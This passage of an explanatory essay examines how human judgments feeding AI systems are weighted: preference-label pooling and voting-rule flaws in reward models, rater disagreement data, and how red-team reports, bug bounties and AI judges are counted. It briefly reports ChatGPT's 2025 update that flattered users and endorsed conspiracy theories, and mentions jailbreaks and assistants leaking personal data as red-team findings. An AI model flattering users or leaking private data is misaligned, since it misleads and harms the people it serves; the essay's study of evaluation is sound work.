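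Long waits cause a separate problem, because a bet ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, 1 pound in ten years is worth 68p today. Unless the market pays interest, a contract certain to pay 1 pound in ten years could trade at 68p, which looks like a 68% chance. In Dana and colleagues' results, prices were more accurate than beliefs shortly before a question closed and less accurate months before. They estimated that, with no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, the two were about equally accurate three months before closing.

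Tied-up money may not fully explain the beliefs' early advantage. Alone, it should have left early prices too far from 0% and 100%, but still higher for likely events than for unlikely ones. But most of the advantage came from telling apart the events that would happen and those that wouldn't.

Betting works poorly for some questions. A contract that pays 100 pounds if AI causes human extinction would trade close to zero even if every trader were terrified, because a winner could not collect. Other bets may never be settled. Suppose people bet on whether a model will help somebody commit a serious fraud if a company releases it. If the company cancels the release because of the price, nobody will ever know who was right.

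An organiser can settle such questions by asking a panel of people. Traders might bet on whether the panel will call an answer harmful, as some already bet on which model will top Arena's ranking. But they would be forecasting the panel's decision, and somebody would still have to decide how much each panel member's judgment counts.

### Betting on what people want

The lack of a correct answer also makes posted stakes less suitable for preferences than for forecasts. Suppose the benefits office lets people put money behind their views on whether its chatbot should call claimants by their first names. Lambert and colleagues' formula would have no outcome to score. If the office returns everyone's money, a stake costs almost nothing, and people with more savings can post more. If it keeps the money, it is selling the decision. Either way, money doesn't move from people with bad judgment to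 people with good judgment, so wealthier people keep their advantage.

The office can still split the question, as Coyne proposes, and use bets for the part that has a factual answer. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a design that collects predictions through a market or wagers in one stage and handles preferences separately. The office's raters could bet on how many deadlines people would miss with each draft, and the trial would settle the bets. If the draft with the fewest missed deadlines also had the harshest tone, claimants could each cast one vote on whether to accept that tone in exchange for fewer missed deadlines.

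## How do preference-label pipelines weight people, and what changes when the weights change?

Most projects that train models on preference labels give each label equal weight, whereas the benefits office would give each claimant one vote. Suppose ten raters compare two styles of answer, X and Y. One rater supplies 100 labels, all for X, and the other nine supply 10 each, all for Y. X wins with 100 of the 190 labels, or 53%, although only one of the ten raters prefers it. If each rater counted equally, Y would win with 90%.

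A short formula shows how far a few busy raters dominate a pool. If person *i* supplies the share *s*<sub>i</sub> of the labels, and each person's labels mostly point the same way, the pool is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

people with equal influence. The ten raters are worth 3.3.

Real pools can be lopsided too. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, and every comparison had equal weight in training. Such a pool is worth at most about 31 people contributing equally, however many others supplied the remaining 20%. This does no harm if the busiest raters judge as everyone else would, but people who compare chatbot answers for weeks may come to prefer different answers from someone who asks one question a day.

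Much of the theory about combining labels leaves this problem out. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that a randomly chosen rater makes each comparison. To apply such results to a real pool of raters, we have to read "most people" as "most labels".

### What pooled training computes

When raters disagree, a single Bradley–Terry model still has to give each answer one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks the answers by a version of the Borda count. With *m* answers, the count for answer *a* is its average win rate against the others:

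$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers get this voting rule even if they meant to stay neutral.

A Borda winner can lose to another answer by majority vote. This happens to B if three of five raters rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

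| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted formula gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of raters prefer B to A.

B wins only because C is in the data; without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Nobody prefers C to B, and C may be just a clumsier version of B, but each comparison between them adds to B's wins. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies are common among chatbot answers and that the Borda count handles them badly. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), suitably reweighting the comparisons can make training robust to such copies. The outcome therefore depends on how a project weights answers as well as how it weights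 people.

Pooled training also ignores how much each person stands to gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for university. If a paragraph about the grant makes 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit and 20% gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units per user. But 80% of the labels favour leaving the paragraph out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

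Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no formula can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons pooled without names, however many there are. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if the differences between raters amount to the same random noise for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a case for limiting the influence of strong preferences, because a model that caters to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

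### Overruling everybody

Pooled training can go against a preference that every rater shares. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a fixed number of points for each joke and a fixed number for a diagram. Among the raters, 60% like jokes and like diagrams even more. The other 40% like diagrams a little and detest jokes. They compare three answers: a plain one, one with a joke and a diagram, and one with two jokes and a diagram. In each comparison, the 60% prefer the answer with more jokes and the 40% prefer the one with fewer, so every comparison splits 60 to 40.

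The best-fitting model gives 0.27 points for each joke and nothing for the diagram. The diagram gets no credit because it never appeared without a joke, and the people who detest jokes rejected the answers that had both. The model then scores two new answers, one with only a diagram and one with only a joke. All the raters would choose the one with the diagram, but the model gives the one with the joke a higher score.

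Better-chosen comparisons would fix that example. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that the problem goes deeper. They test training against two axioms, or basic requirements, from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if everybody prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher rank.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result should be that ranking.

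They study linear reward models, which add up points for features as in the example. For these models, Bradley–Terry training and a wide range of similar methods can violate both axioms, even when every rater has ranked all the answers in question. A model that can give each answer any score satisfies the first axiom and violates only the second, as it did with the five raters.

Real reward models fall in between, because the last step of a large reward model often adds up features, but training also changes those features. The theorem therefore points to a possible problem in real systems but doesn't measure it. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers largely by how many others they beat by majority, and never overrides a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that breaks the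 two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry training, and leaves more flexible models to future work.

### How much benefit can pooling lose?

Flanigan and colleagues compared voting rules by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the benefit of the best option and that of the winner. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply this measure to training in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each answer gives a user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. When β is 5, a user who would get full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

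If each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With β at 5, *D* is about 2.5, so even the best method may end up with an answer that gives people about 40% of the benefit they could have had. For RLHF, the worst case is greater than *D* and at most *D*², or about 6.4.

These figures apply when training can move the model to any answer. Designers usually keep the model close to its original behaviour, which can make the result much worse. Suppose a recipe chatbot can write recipes with exact timings, plain recipes or recipes in verse. For 97% of users, the timed recipe is worth 1, the plain one 0.2 and the verse nothing. The other 3% love verse and get nothing from the rest. Almost all the comparisons in the data are between a timed recipe and either a plain one or one in verse. With β at 5,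 users prefer verse to the timed recipe in 3.6% of comparisons and plain to the timed recipe in 3.2%, so the reward model scores verse higher than plain.

If the original chatbot hardly ever writes timed recipes, and the designers don't let training change it much, the realistic outcomes are plain recipes and verse. Training produces verse, although the average user gets 6.5 times as much benefit from a plain recipe. Plain would beat verse in 71% of direct comparisons, but the raters almost never saw the two together. Here the pool favours a tiny minority, so giving minorities more weight would make things worse.

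Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β, and that they have no limit for some ways of choosing pairs. Their construction needs raters to compare answers very different from those the model normally writes. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when raters compare the model's own typical answers.

Arena's ranking uses the same kind of fit, so by this analysis its top model could serve the average visitor much worse than a lower-ranked model would. Gölz and colleagues worry in particular that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, which addresses this worry but not the loss that comes from differences between visitors.

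The method that reaches the limit *D* is Nash learning from human feedback. It predicts which answer would win each contest, rather than scoring answers, then looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mix the designers allow. With the five raters above, it would always choose A. Its guarantee holds whichever pairs the raters see. But when there are only two answers, it picks the one the majority prefers, so it would also leave out the paragraph on Pell Grants.

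### Inferring skill from agreement

A project may want to give careful raters more weight without having an answer key to test them. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracy together. For yes-or-no questions, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of questions on which they match the current guesses.
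3. Work out new probabilities for the answers, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The third step weights people by skill using the log-odds formula, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones, and adjusts for how common each answer is. The full method also estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true answer. These rates can reveal a rater who spots every dangerous dose but often flags safe ones too.

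The method suits questions of fact because people who know the answer agree with one another, while people who guess make different mistakes. It fails if the guessers share a mistake, because they would then look like experts and the real expert would look careless.

On questions of value, the method gives raters in the minority low weights, as if they were incompetent. Suppose ten raters say whether each of 100 jokes is offensive. Seven share one standard, three share another, and the standards differ on 40 of the jokes. The three match the majority 60% of the time and get a weight of 0.41 each. The seven always match it and get 4.60 each if the project caps accuracy at 99%. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to less than 4%, though nobody made a mistake. If the standards differed on 60 jokes, the three would get negative weights.

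Few answer pairs have labels from more than one person, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model more often, while casual ones may pick at random, so a user's attentiveness can be estimated from their past choices. The method has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's, because a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers looks inattentive.

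Weighting raters by how consistent they are also favors some judgments over others. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the raters called prompts more harmful. Giving them extra weight would therefore make a chatbot stricter, whether or not anyone intended that.

### How much do people disagree?

These weights would matter little if people nearly always agreed. The usual three to five raters per conversation are too few to compare groups of people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were spread fairly evenly over four ethnic groups, with a smaller multiracial group. Another 173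 raters in India and the United States judged parts of a set of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and White raters by the share who chose the most popular response. No group agreed nearly enough for one member to represent the rest.

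*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday use instead. At the end of 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about values or controversial topics, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. They were much more divided on whether a model should share their values; their ratings averaged 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26.

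The ranking of the models depended on which people the researchers counted. Compared with the overall ranking, one model gained seven places among people in Africa, another lost seven in Asia, and a third lost four in the United States. Some of this is probably chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so people in different regions may have tested a model on different things.

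Kirk and colleagues had samples of people pick the model they rated highest, then measured how everyone else would fare with it. In the American data, 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than 100 representative people. A sample of 100 white people chose better for the population on average than a representative sample, but left non-white people worse off. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

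Forcing people to choose one answer may exaggerate these disagreements. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, marking each answer as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt. A person asked when Malaysia became independent, for instance, might accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Training only on the most popular answer would discard the rest.

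The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, since in 70% of their judgments they accepted more than one. It can't show whether different groups of Malaysians accept different answers, because the researchers assigned prompts at random and some age groups had only one member.

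People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed the PRISM data and found that the typical participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the near-identical exchanges they had rated. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. In PluriHarms, a newer set of harm ratings, the typical rater did this for 37% of similar prompts. One rater scored a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

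For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. A rater who picks their favourite with a probability of 80% each time would match their own earlier choice at that rate:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Two people with exactly the same tastes would agree only 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons in 2022. The tasks were different, but the figures suggest that much of what looks like disagreement over values may be people judging inconsistently.

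Disagreement only partly follows group lines. A rater's region or ethnicity helps a little in predicting which answers they will like. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were. Even if a project balances its groups perfectly, most of the disagreement will still be within them.

### Four ways to change the weights

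Suppose a bank must choose one style of answer for its chatbot: links to the right pages, a short summary, or step-by-step instructions. Its younger customers rate these 10, 9 and 7 out of 10, and its older customers rate them 0, 5 and 8. Younger people make up 70% of the customers and 80% of the raters, and they supplied 90% of the labels. The table assumes that the bank has these ratings and can compare them between groups, which preference labels alone would not allow.

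| Rule | Links | Summary | Steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per label | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.1 | Links |
| Equal weight per person | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.2 | Summary |
| Weights that match the customers | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.3 | Summary |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 0 | 5 | 7 | Steps |
| A separate model for each group | 10 for younger | – | 8 for older | Links and steps |

Equal weight per person is the easiest change, since it needs only a record of who supplied each label. It gives up precision, because a rater with two careless labels counts as much as one with 2,000 careful ones. It also gives more influence to anybody who can open several accounts. A project can compromise by weighting each person by the square root of their number of labels. In the example with ten raters, X would then get 26% of the weight, between the 53% it has by labels and the 10% it has by people.

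Weights that match a population work like the raking in the LEAP survey, and they can make results less precise. White people make up 24% of the 104 DICES raters and about 58% of Americans, so matching the US population would give each white rater more than four times the weight of the average other rater. The weighted result would be about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted people. This correction also works only for traits the project has recorded, and it can't give weight to people who are missing altogether. PRISM, for example, has participants from every region, but all of them speak English and work on one online platform.

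Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the best-known rule for protecting the worst-off group in 2024, under the name MaxMin-RLHF. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \text{average of } r_g \text{ over the answers that } \pi \text{ gives}$$

Here π is the chatbot and *r*<sub>g</sub> is the reward model for group *g*. The full method also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. At the bank, replacing the summary with step-by-step instructions would raise the older customers' rating by 3 points and lower the younger customers' rating by 2. Because there are more younger customers, the average would fall from 7.8 to 7.3.

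Group size makes no difference under this rule. If 1% of customers disliked every style, the chatbot would follow their ranking and ignore everybody else's. The rule also depends on comparing scores between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't support. Adding 3 points to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice the same but can change which group seems worst off. Somebody has to set a common zero, and that decision can determine the result.

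Separate models do best in the table, averaging 9.4 across all customers. PRISM also supports using them, since it found that no model was the favourite of even half the participants. But the older customers' model would have to learn from a tenth of the labels. The bank would also have to guess which model each customer wants, and it might guess wrong for a 70-year-old programmer who doesn't want step-by-step instructions. Training a model for each person would be risky because people contradict themselves so often that the model could learn a passing mood as a lasting preference.

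Some decisions can't be split among separate systems. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a government that needs one system for everyone. They add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues want designers to choose a voting rule openly instead of leaving it to the training formula. They suggest two places to put it. In one version, several raters rank the same set of answers, and the rule combines their rankings before the reward model trains on them. The designers could use ranked pairs, for example, and avoid the Borda count's failure with the five raters. But with five raters for each set of answers, the same budget covers a fifth as many sets.

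Like jury learning, the other version predicts people's ratings, but it replaces the jury that the developer picks with an imaginary population that matches the people the system will affect. This needs fewer labels, but its accuracy depends on how well people's traits predict their ratings, and PRISM and DICES suggest that traits are a rough guide.

They also discuss who should supply the labels. A project could choose a representative sample, as Coyne suggests, let the people affected elect representatives, or let them pass their say to somebody they trust. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether experienced raters should count for more, and whether raters who influence one another should count for less.

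A project can also keep the disagreement in the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one that predicts a range of scores for each answer, then judged answers cautiously, by the low end of the range. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the cautious model. The cautious model was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions. If it came from groups of people, the same caution would let a modest number of objectors block an answer that most users want.

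When a chatbot doesn't have to pick a single answer, it can present several together, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules for selecting them. Someone who asks when Malaysia became independent could get both 1957 and 1963, with a line on what happened in each year. This doesn't help when the chatbot must either give a drug dose or refuse.

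## How should red-team reports be counted?

Suppose a hundred testers each try to get a shop's customer-service assistant to reveal a customer's home address. Only one succeeds, and the developer reproduces the result. If each tester's result counted as a vote on whether the assistant is safe, it would pass by 99 to 1. But the other 99 testers have shown only that the flaw is hard to find, and the assistant can keep giving out addresses until somebody fixes it.

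Testers can easily miss a failure that matters. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test conversations will all go well. At that rate, an assistant that has a million conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

A developer needs to know whether a reported failure really happens, how severe it is, and how common it is. Averaging testers' ratings mixes these up. If one tester out of 100 finds the failure and rates it 10 out of 10, and the others put 0, the average is 0.1, which looks like a trivial problem that everyone noticed.

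Whether a red-team report is valid is a question of fact, and a good test can settle it without weighting anyone's opinion. How severe the failure is depends partly on values, so it makes sense to split that judgment as Coyne proposes. Experts, weighted by track record, estimate the damage, and a representative panel or the people at risk judge how bad it would be. To find out how common the failure is, the developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, each counted equally.

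A red-team report is harder to verify for a chatbot than for ordinary software, because the same question can get different answers. If a failure occurs in 10% of attempts, a developer who tries once will usually miss it. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A reliable log of the original conversation shows that the failure happened at least once.

Some failures exist only as a pattern across many cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank's loan algorithm that refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. One refused applicant may be unable to tell discrimination from an ordinary refusal, but a few hundred applicants together could.

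### Which reports should a developer check first?

Say that 20% of a tester's past reports were valid, and the tester now reports a failure that could cause a million pounds' worth of harm. Checking the report costs 2,000 pounds. If *p* is the chance that the report is valid, *H* the harm that a fix would prevent and *c* the cost of checking, the check is worthwhile when

$$p \times H > c$$

Here *p* × *H* is 200,000 pounds, a hundred times the cost. The report is probably wrong, but ignoring it would be a bad bet unless the chance that it is valid were below 0.2%.

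A developer who can't check everything can start with the reports that promise the most per pound spent.

| Report | Reporter's past reports that were valid | Possible harm (pounds) | Cost of checking (pounds) | Expected harm prevented per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks medical records | 20% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Gives wrong delivery dates | 90% | 10,000 | 500 | 18 |
| Writes rude poems | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

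A reporter's track record affects how soon a report is checked, but it should not decide whether the report is accepted. Once the developer has seen the assistant leak a medical record, it doesn't matter that the reporter is usually wrong. The reporter's track record matters again if the check finds nothing. If a check catches 90% of real failures, finding nothing lowers the chance that the report is valid from 20% to 2.4%. With a million pounds at stake, a second check is still worth paying for.

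The first estimate of harm usually comes from the reporter, who may exaggerate, so reviewers often take a quick look before they do a full check. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. Reviewers asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The reviewers returned most reports at the first stage.

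A quick first look at each report saves money, but rejecting a valid report can cost more than the look saves. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports like the one about medical records, and 20 are valid. Checking them all fully would cost 200,000 pounds. A first look that costs 100 pounds a report and removes three quarters of the invalid ones would cut the total to 90,000 pounds. If it also removed one valid report, the developer would save 112,000 pounds but leave a million pounds' worth of harm in place.

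Reviewers at DEF CON most often rejected reports for giving another example of a known weakness rather than evidence of a systematic flaw. One example proves that a failure exists, but a developer who already knew about the failure learns little from it. The reviewers began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Testers then mass-produced single examples of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, and the reviewers stopped paying for those after the first day.

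### Do reviewers agree about harm?

Reviewers may agree on what a model wrote but disagree about whether it is harmful. In the Anthropic study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to behave badly. Three reviewers then judged how successful 1,000 of these attempts had been. With ratings on a five-point scale, agreement between the reviewers and the crowdworkers, who had rated their own attempts, was only 0.32 (0 is chance level). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the crowdworkers' ratings.

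About 15% of the testers, some 50 people, made 80% of the attempts, so the overall success rate mostly reflects what they tried. Correcting for this did not change the main results, though. The researchers also doubted whether crowdworkers knew enough about subjects such as chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

Later studies found more agreement in places. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate answers on a five-point scale and excluded their ratings of their own prompts. Agreement was 0.80 overall but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which hardly matters for safety. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, also found that raters who disagreed were mostly one step apart, though one step can still matter if it separates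 acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to make better use of disagreement between raters. For *STAR*, they collected 8,360 conversations in which testers tried to make a chatbot break a particular rule. They matched the raters to the rule, so medical professionals judged medical answers and members of the targeted group judged hate speech. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations, then gave and explained their own score, and the researchers kept all three.

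People outside the targeted group also rated some of the conversations, to test whether matching made a difference. Members of the group said the chatbot had probably or definitely broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's remark pass unchallenged.

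These figures can't show who was right, and, as in DICES, one member can't speak for a whole group. But a group's members are better placed than outsiders to notice when an answer insults the group, and they also have the most at stake.

The way a project settles disagreements between raters can change its results more than the choice of raters does. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models harm disabled people, pairs of raters agreed on 382 answers and called 17.5% of those harmful. They disagreed on another 143, and a fifth rater judged 57 of these harmful. By that rater's judgment, the disputed answers were more than twice as likely to be harmful as the agreed ones, so dropping them would have hidden much of the problem. The overall rate of harmful answers is 13% if both raters in a pair must call an answer harmful, 24% if the fifth rater settles disagreements, and 40% if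 one rater in the pair is enough.

Letting one objection decide would catch more dangerous answers but also produce many false alarms. If each of ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 40% of harmless answers will get at least one objection. A single objection is a good reason for a closer look, ideally by someone who knows the subject.

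### When AI does the judging

Most red-teaming studies now leave at least some of these judgments to software. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. The researchers then gave the same 1,040 answers from two models to eight automated judges. The judges were unanimous on 928 answers and disagreed on the other 112. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the 1,040 answers harmful, and the judges disagreed on 39 of those.

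One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable and another rated the newer model as more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as one judge flagging 32 answers that appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The judges also used different criteria. Some checked whether the model had done what it was asked, and others checked whether the answer could cause harm. The cut-off also affected the results. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

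*X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests AI agents that act across several online services, used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the harm rate was 50.0% if counting a case as harmful took only one judge's verdict and 19.6% if both had to agree. The GPT judge was more lenient than the Claude judge towards three of the four models tested, while the Claude judge was more lenient towards the fourth, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Four models are too few to prove favouritism, but a developer would be wise not to use its own model as the only judge.

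### Reputation in bug bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and the platforms that run these "bug bounties" keep reporters' track records. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter starts with 100 points. A valid report adds 7, one that the company finds not applicable subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A reward that is large by the programme's own standards can add up to 50 more. Reporters with a high reputation can get invitations to private programmes, and HackerOne limits how many reports a person can submit if their reputation drops.

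Someone who independently finds a flaw that another person has already reported gets at most 2 points, and someone who submits it after the original report is public can lose 5. One confirmed report is enough to establish that a flaw exists, so copying it should not be rewarded. In a vote, by contrast, the tenth report of a flaw would count as much as the first.

A total score favours people who submit many reports, so HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* introduces two averages. Signal measures validity as a reporter's average points per report, and Impact measures severity as their average points per reward. In the platform's example, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, so Alice's next report is more likely to be valid.

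A reporter's record does not decide how severe a new flaw is. Security teams often rate severity from 0 to 10 using a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Where a programme uses HackerOne's checking service, HackerOne staff validate the report and the customer's team then reviews its severity, so the company that has to pay for the flaw has a large say in the rating.

AI companies have adopted much of this system. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% ran bounties, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same severity levels and prices as for ordinary software. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI, and Google assesses both the impact of a flaw and its probability.

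Many programmes exclude the failures that red-teamers most often look for. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three accepted reports of them. The companies' reasons included no measurable security impact, results they could not reproduce, and flaws they could not fix. A flaw that nobody can fix may still be a reason to delay a release, so a company that refuses such reports loses information it could use.

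These rules are changing. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bounty still excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find elsewhere.

### Sharing reports between companies

A flaw in one AI model often affects others, but companies rarely share reports with competitors. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for outsiders to disclose AI flaws, with a sample workflow and a worksheet for reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could route such reports. For example, a developer would subscribe to reports about its own models, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Testers who follow the rules in good faith would have legal protection.

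Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built a reporting tool along these lines, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They first compared 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know a model's exact version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. FLARE-AI's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and the answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can send the report to many organisations at once. The researchers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

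The tool also allows anonymous reports, which only 3 of the 12 existing systems do. An employee who fears dismissal may need anonymity, but the recipient then has to judge the report by its contents, without knowing the reporter's track record.

### Newcomers and people who report once

A reputation system can shut out people who have no record yet. In 2026 the team behind Node.js, software that many websites run on, began to require a Signal of at least 1.0 from reporters who already had a Signal score. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the team had received more than 30 reports in a month, many of them poor, and could no longer cope. Newcomers could still send in a few reports at first, but since 19 February they have had to contact the team through Slack instead.

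If a reporter's reports are all either valid or not applicable, half of them must be valid to reach a Signal of 1.0. The tester who warned about medical records, with 20% of reports valid, would have a Signal of −2.6 and could not use the HackerOne channel, although that warning was well worth checking. The Node.js team reasonably objects that time spent on bad reports delays the good ones. But a queue also deals with that problem, and it can move an alarming report from an unknown person to the front.

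To place newcomers in the queue, a developer can start from the average reporter and adjust as results come in. If someone has sent *n* reports and *v* were valid, a reasonable estimate for the next one is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{v + k\,p_0}{n + k}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of all reports that are valid, and *k* sets how slowly the estimate moves away from it. With *p*<sub>0</sub> at 20% and *k* at 10, a newcomer starts at 20%, rises to 33% after two valid reports, and would fall to 10% after ten invalid ones. The developer should also check a few low-ranked reports at random. Otherwise people near the bottom of the queue never get the chance to improve their records, and the developer never finds out what it is missing.

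Someone harmed by an AI system may report once and never again, so a developer can't learn much about that person from any formula. The number of people who describe the same problem can be more useful. In April 2025 users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it flatter them and endorse conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem affected many people and led to entertaining posts. Even a serious failure may attract no attention if it affects a small group.

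Counting reports can also mislead because some people report more readily than others. Suppose an assistant fails 1% of its 10,000 English-speaking users and 10% of its 1,000 Somali-speaking users, so 100 people in each group have a bad experience. If 10% of those English speakers and 2% of those Somali speakers report it, the developer receives ten reports from the first group and two from the second. The Somali speakers seem to have less trouble, although they were ten times as likely to have a bad experience. The developer could correct for this by checking a random sample of conversations in each language.

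## Which weighting rules are hardest to manipulate?

Some people skew a count of reports unintentionally because they report more readily than others. Others do it on purpose, either by misreporting their opinions or by posing as many people. A project has to guard against both tactics, because a rule that makes lying pointless can still offer no protection against fake accounts.
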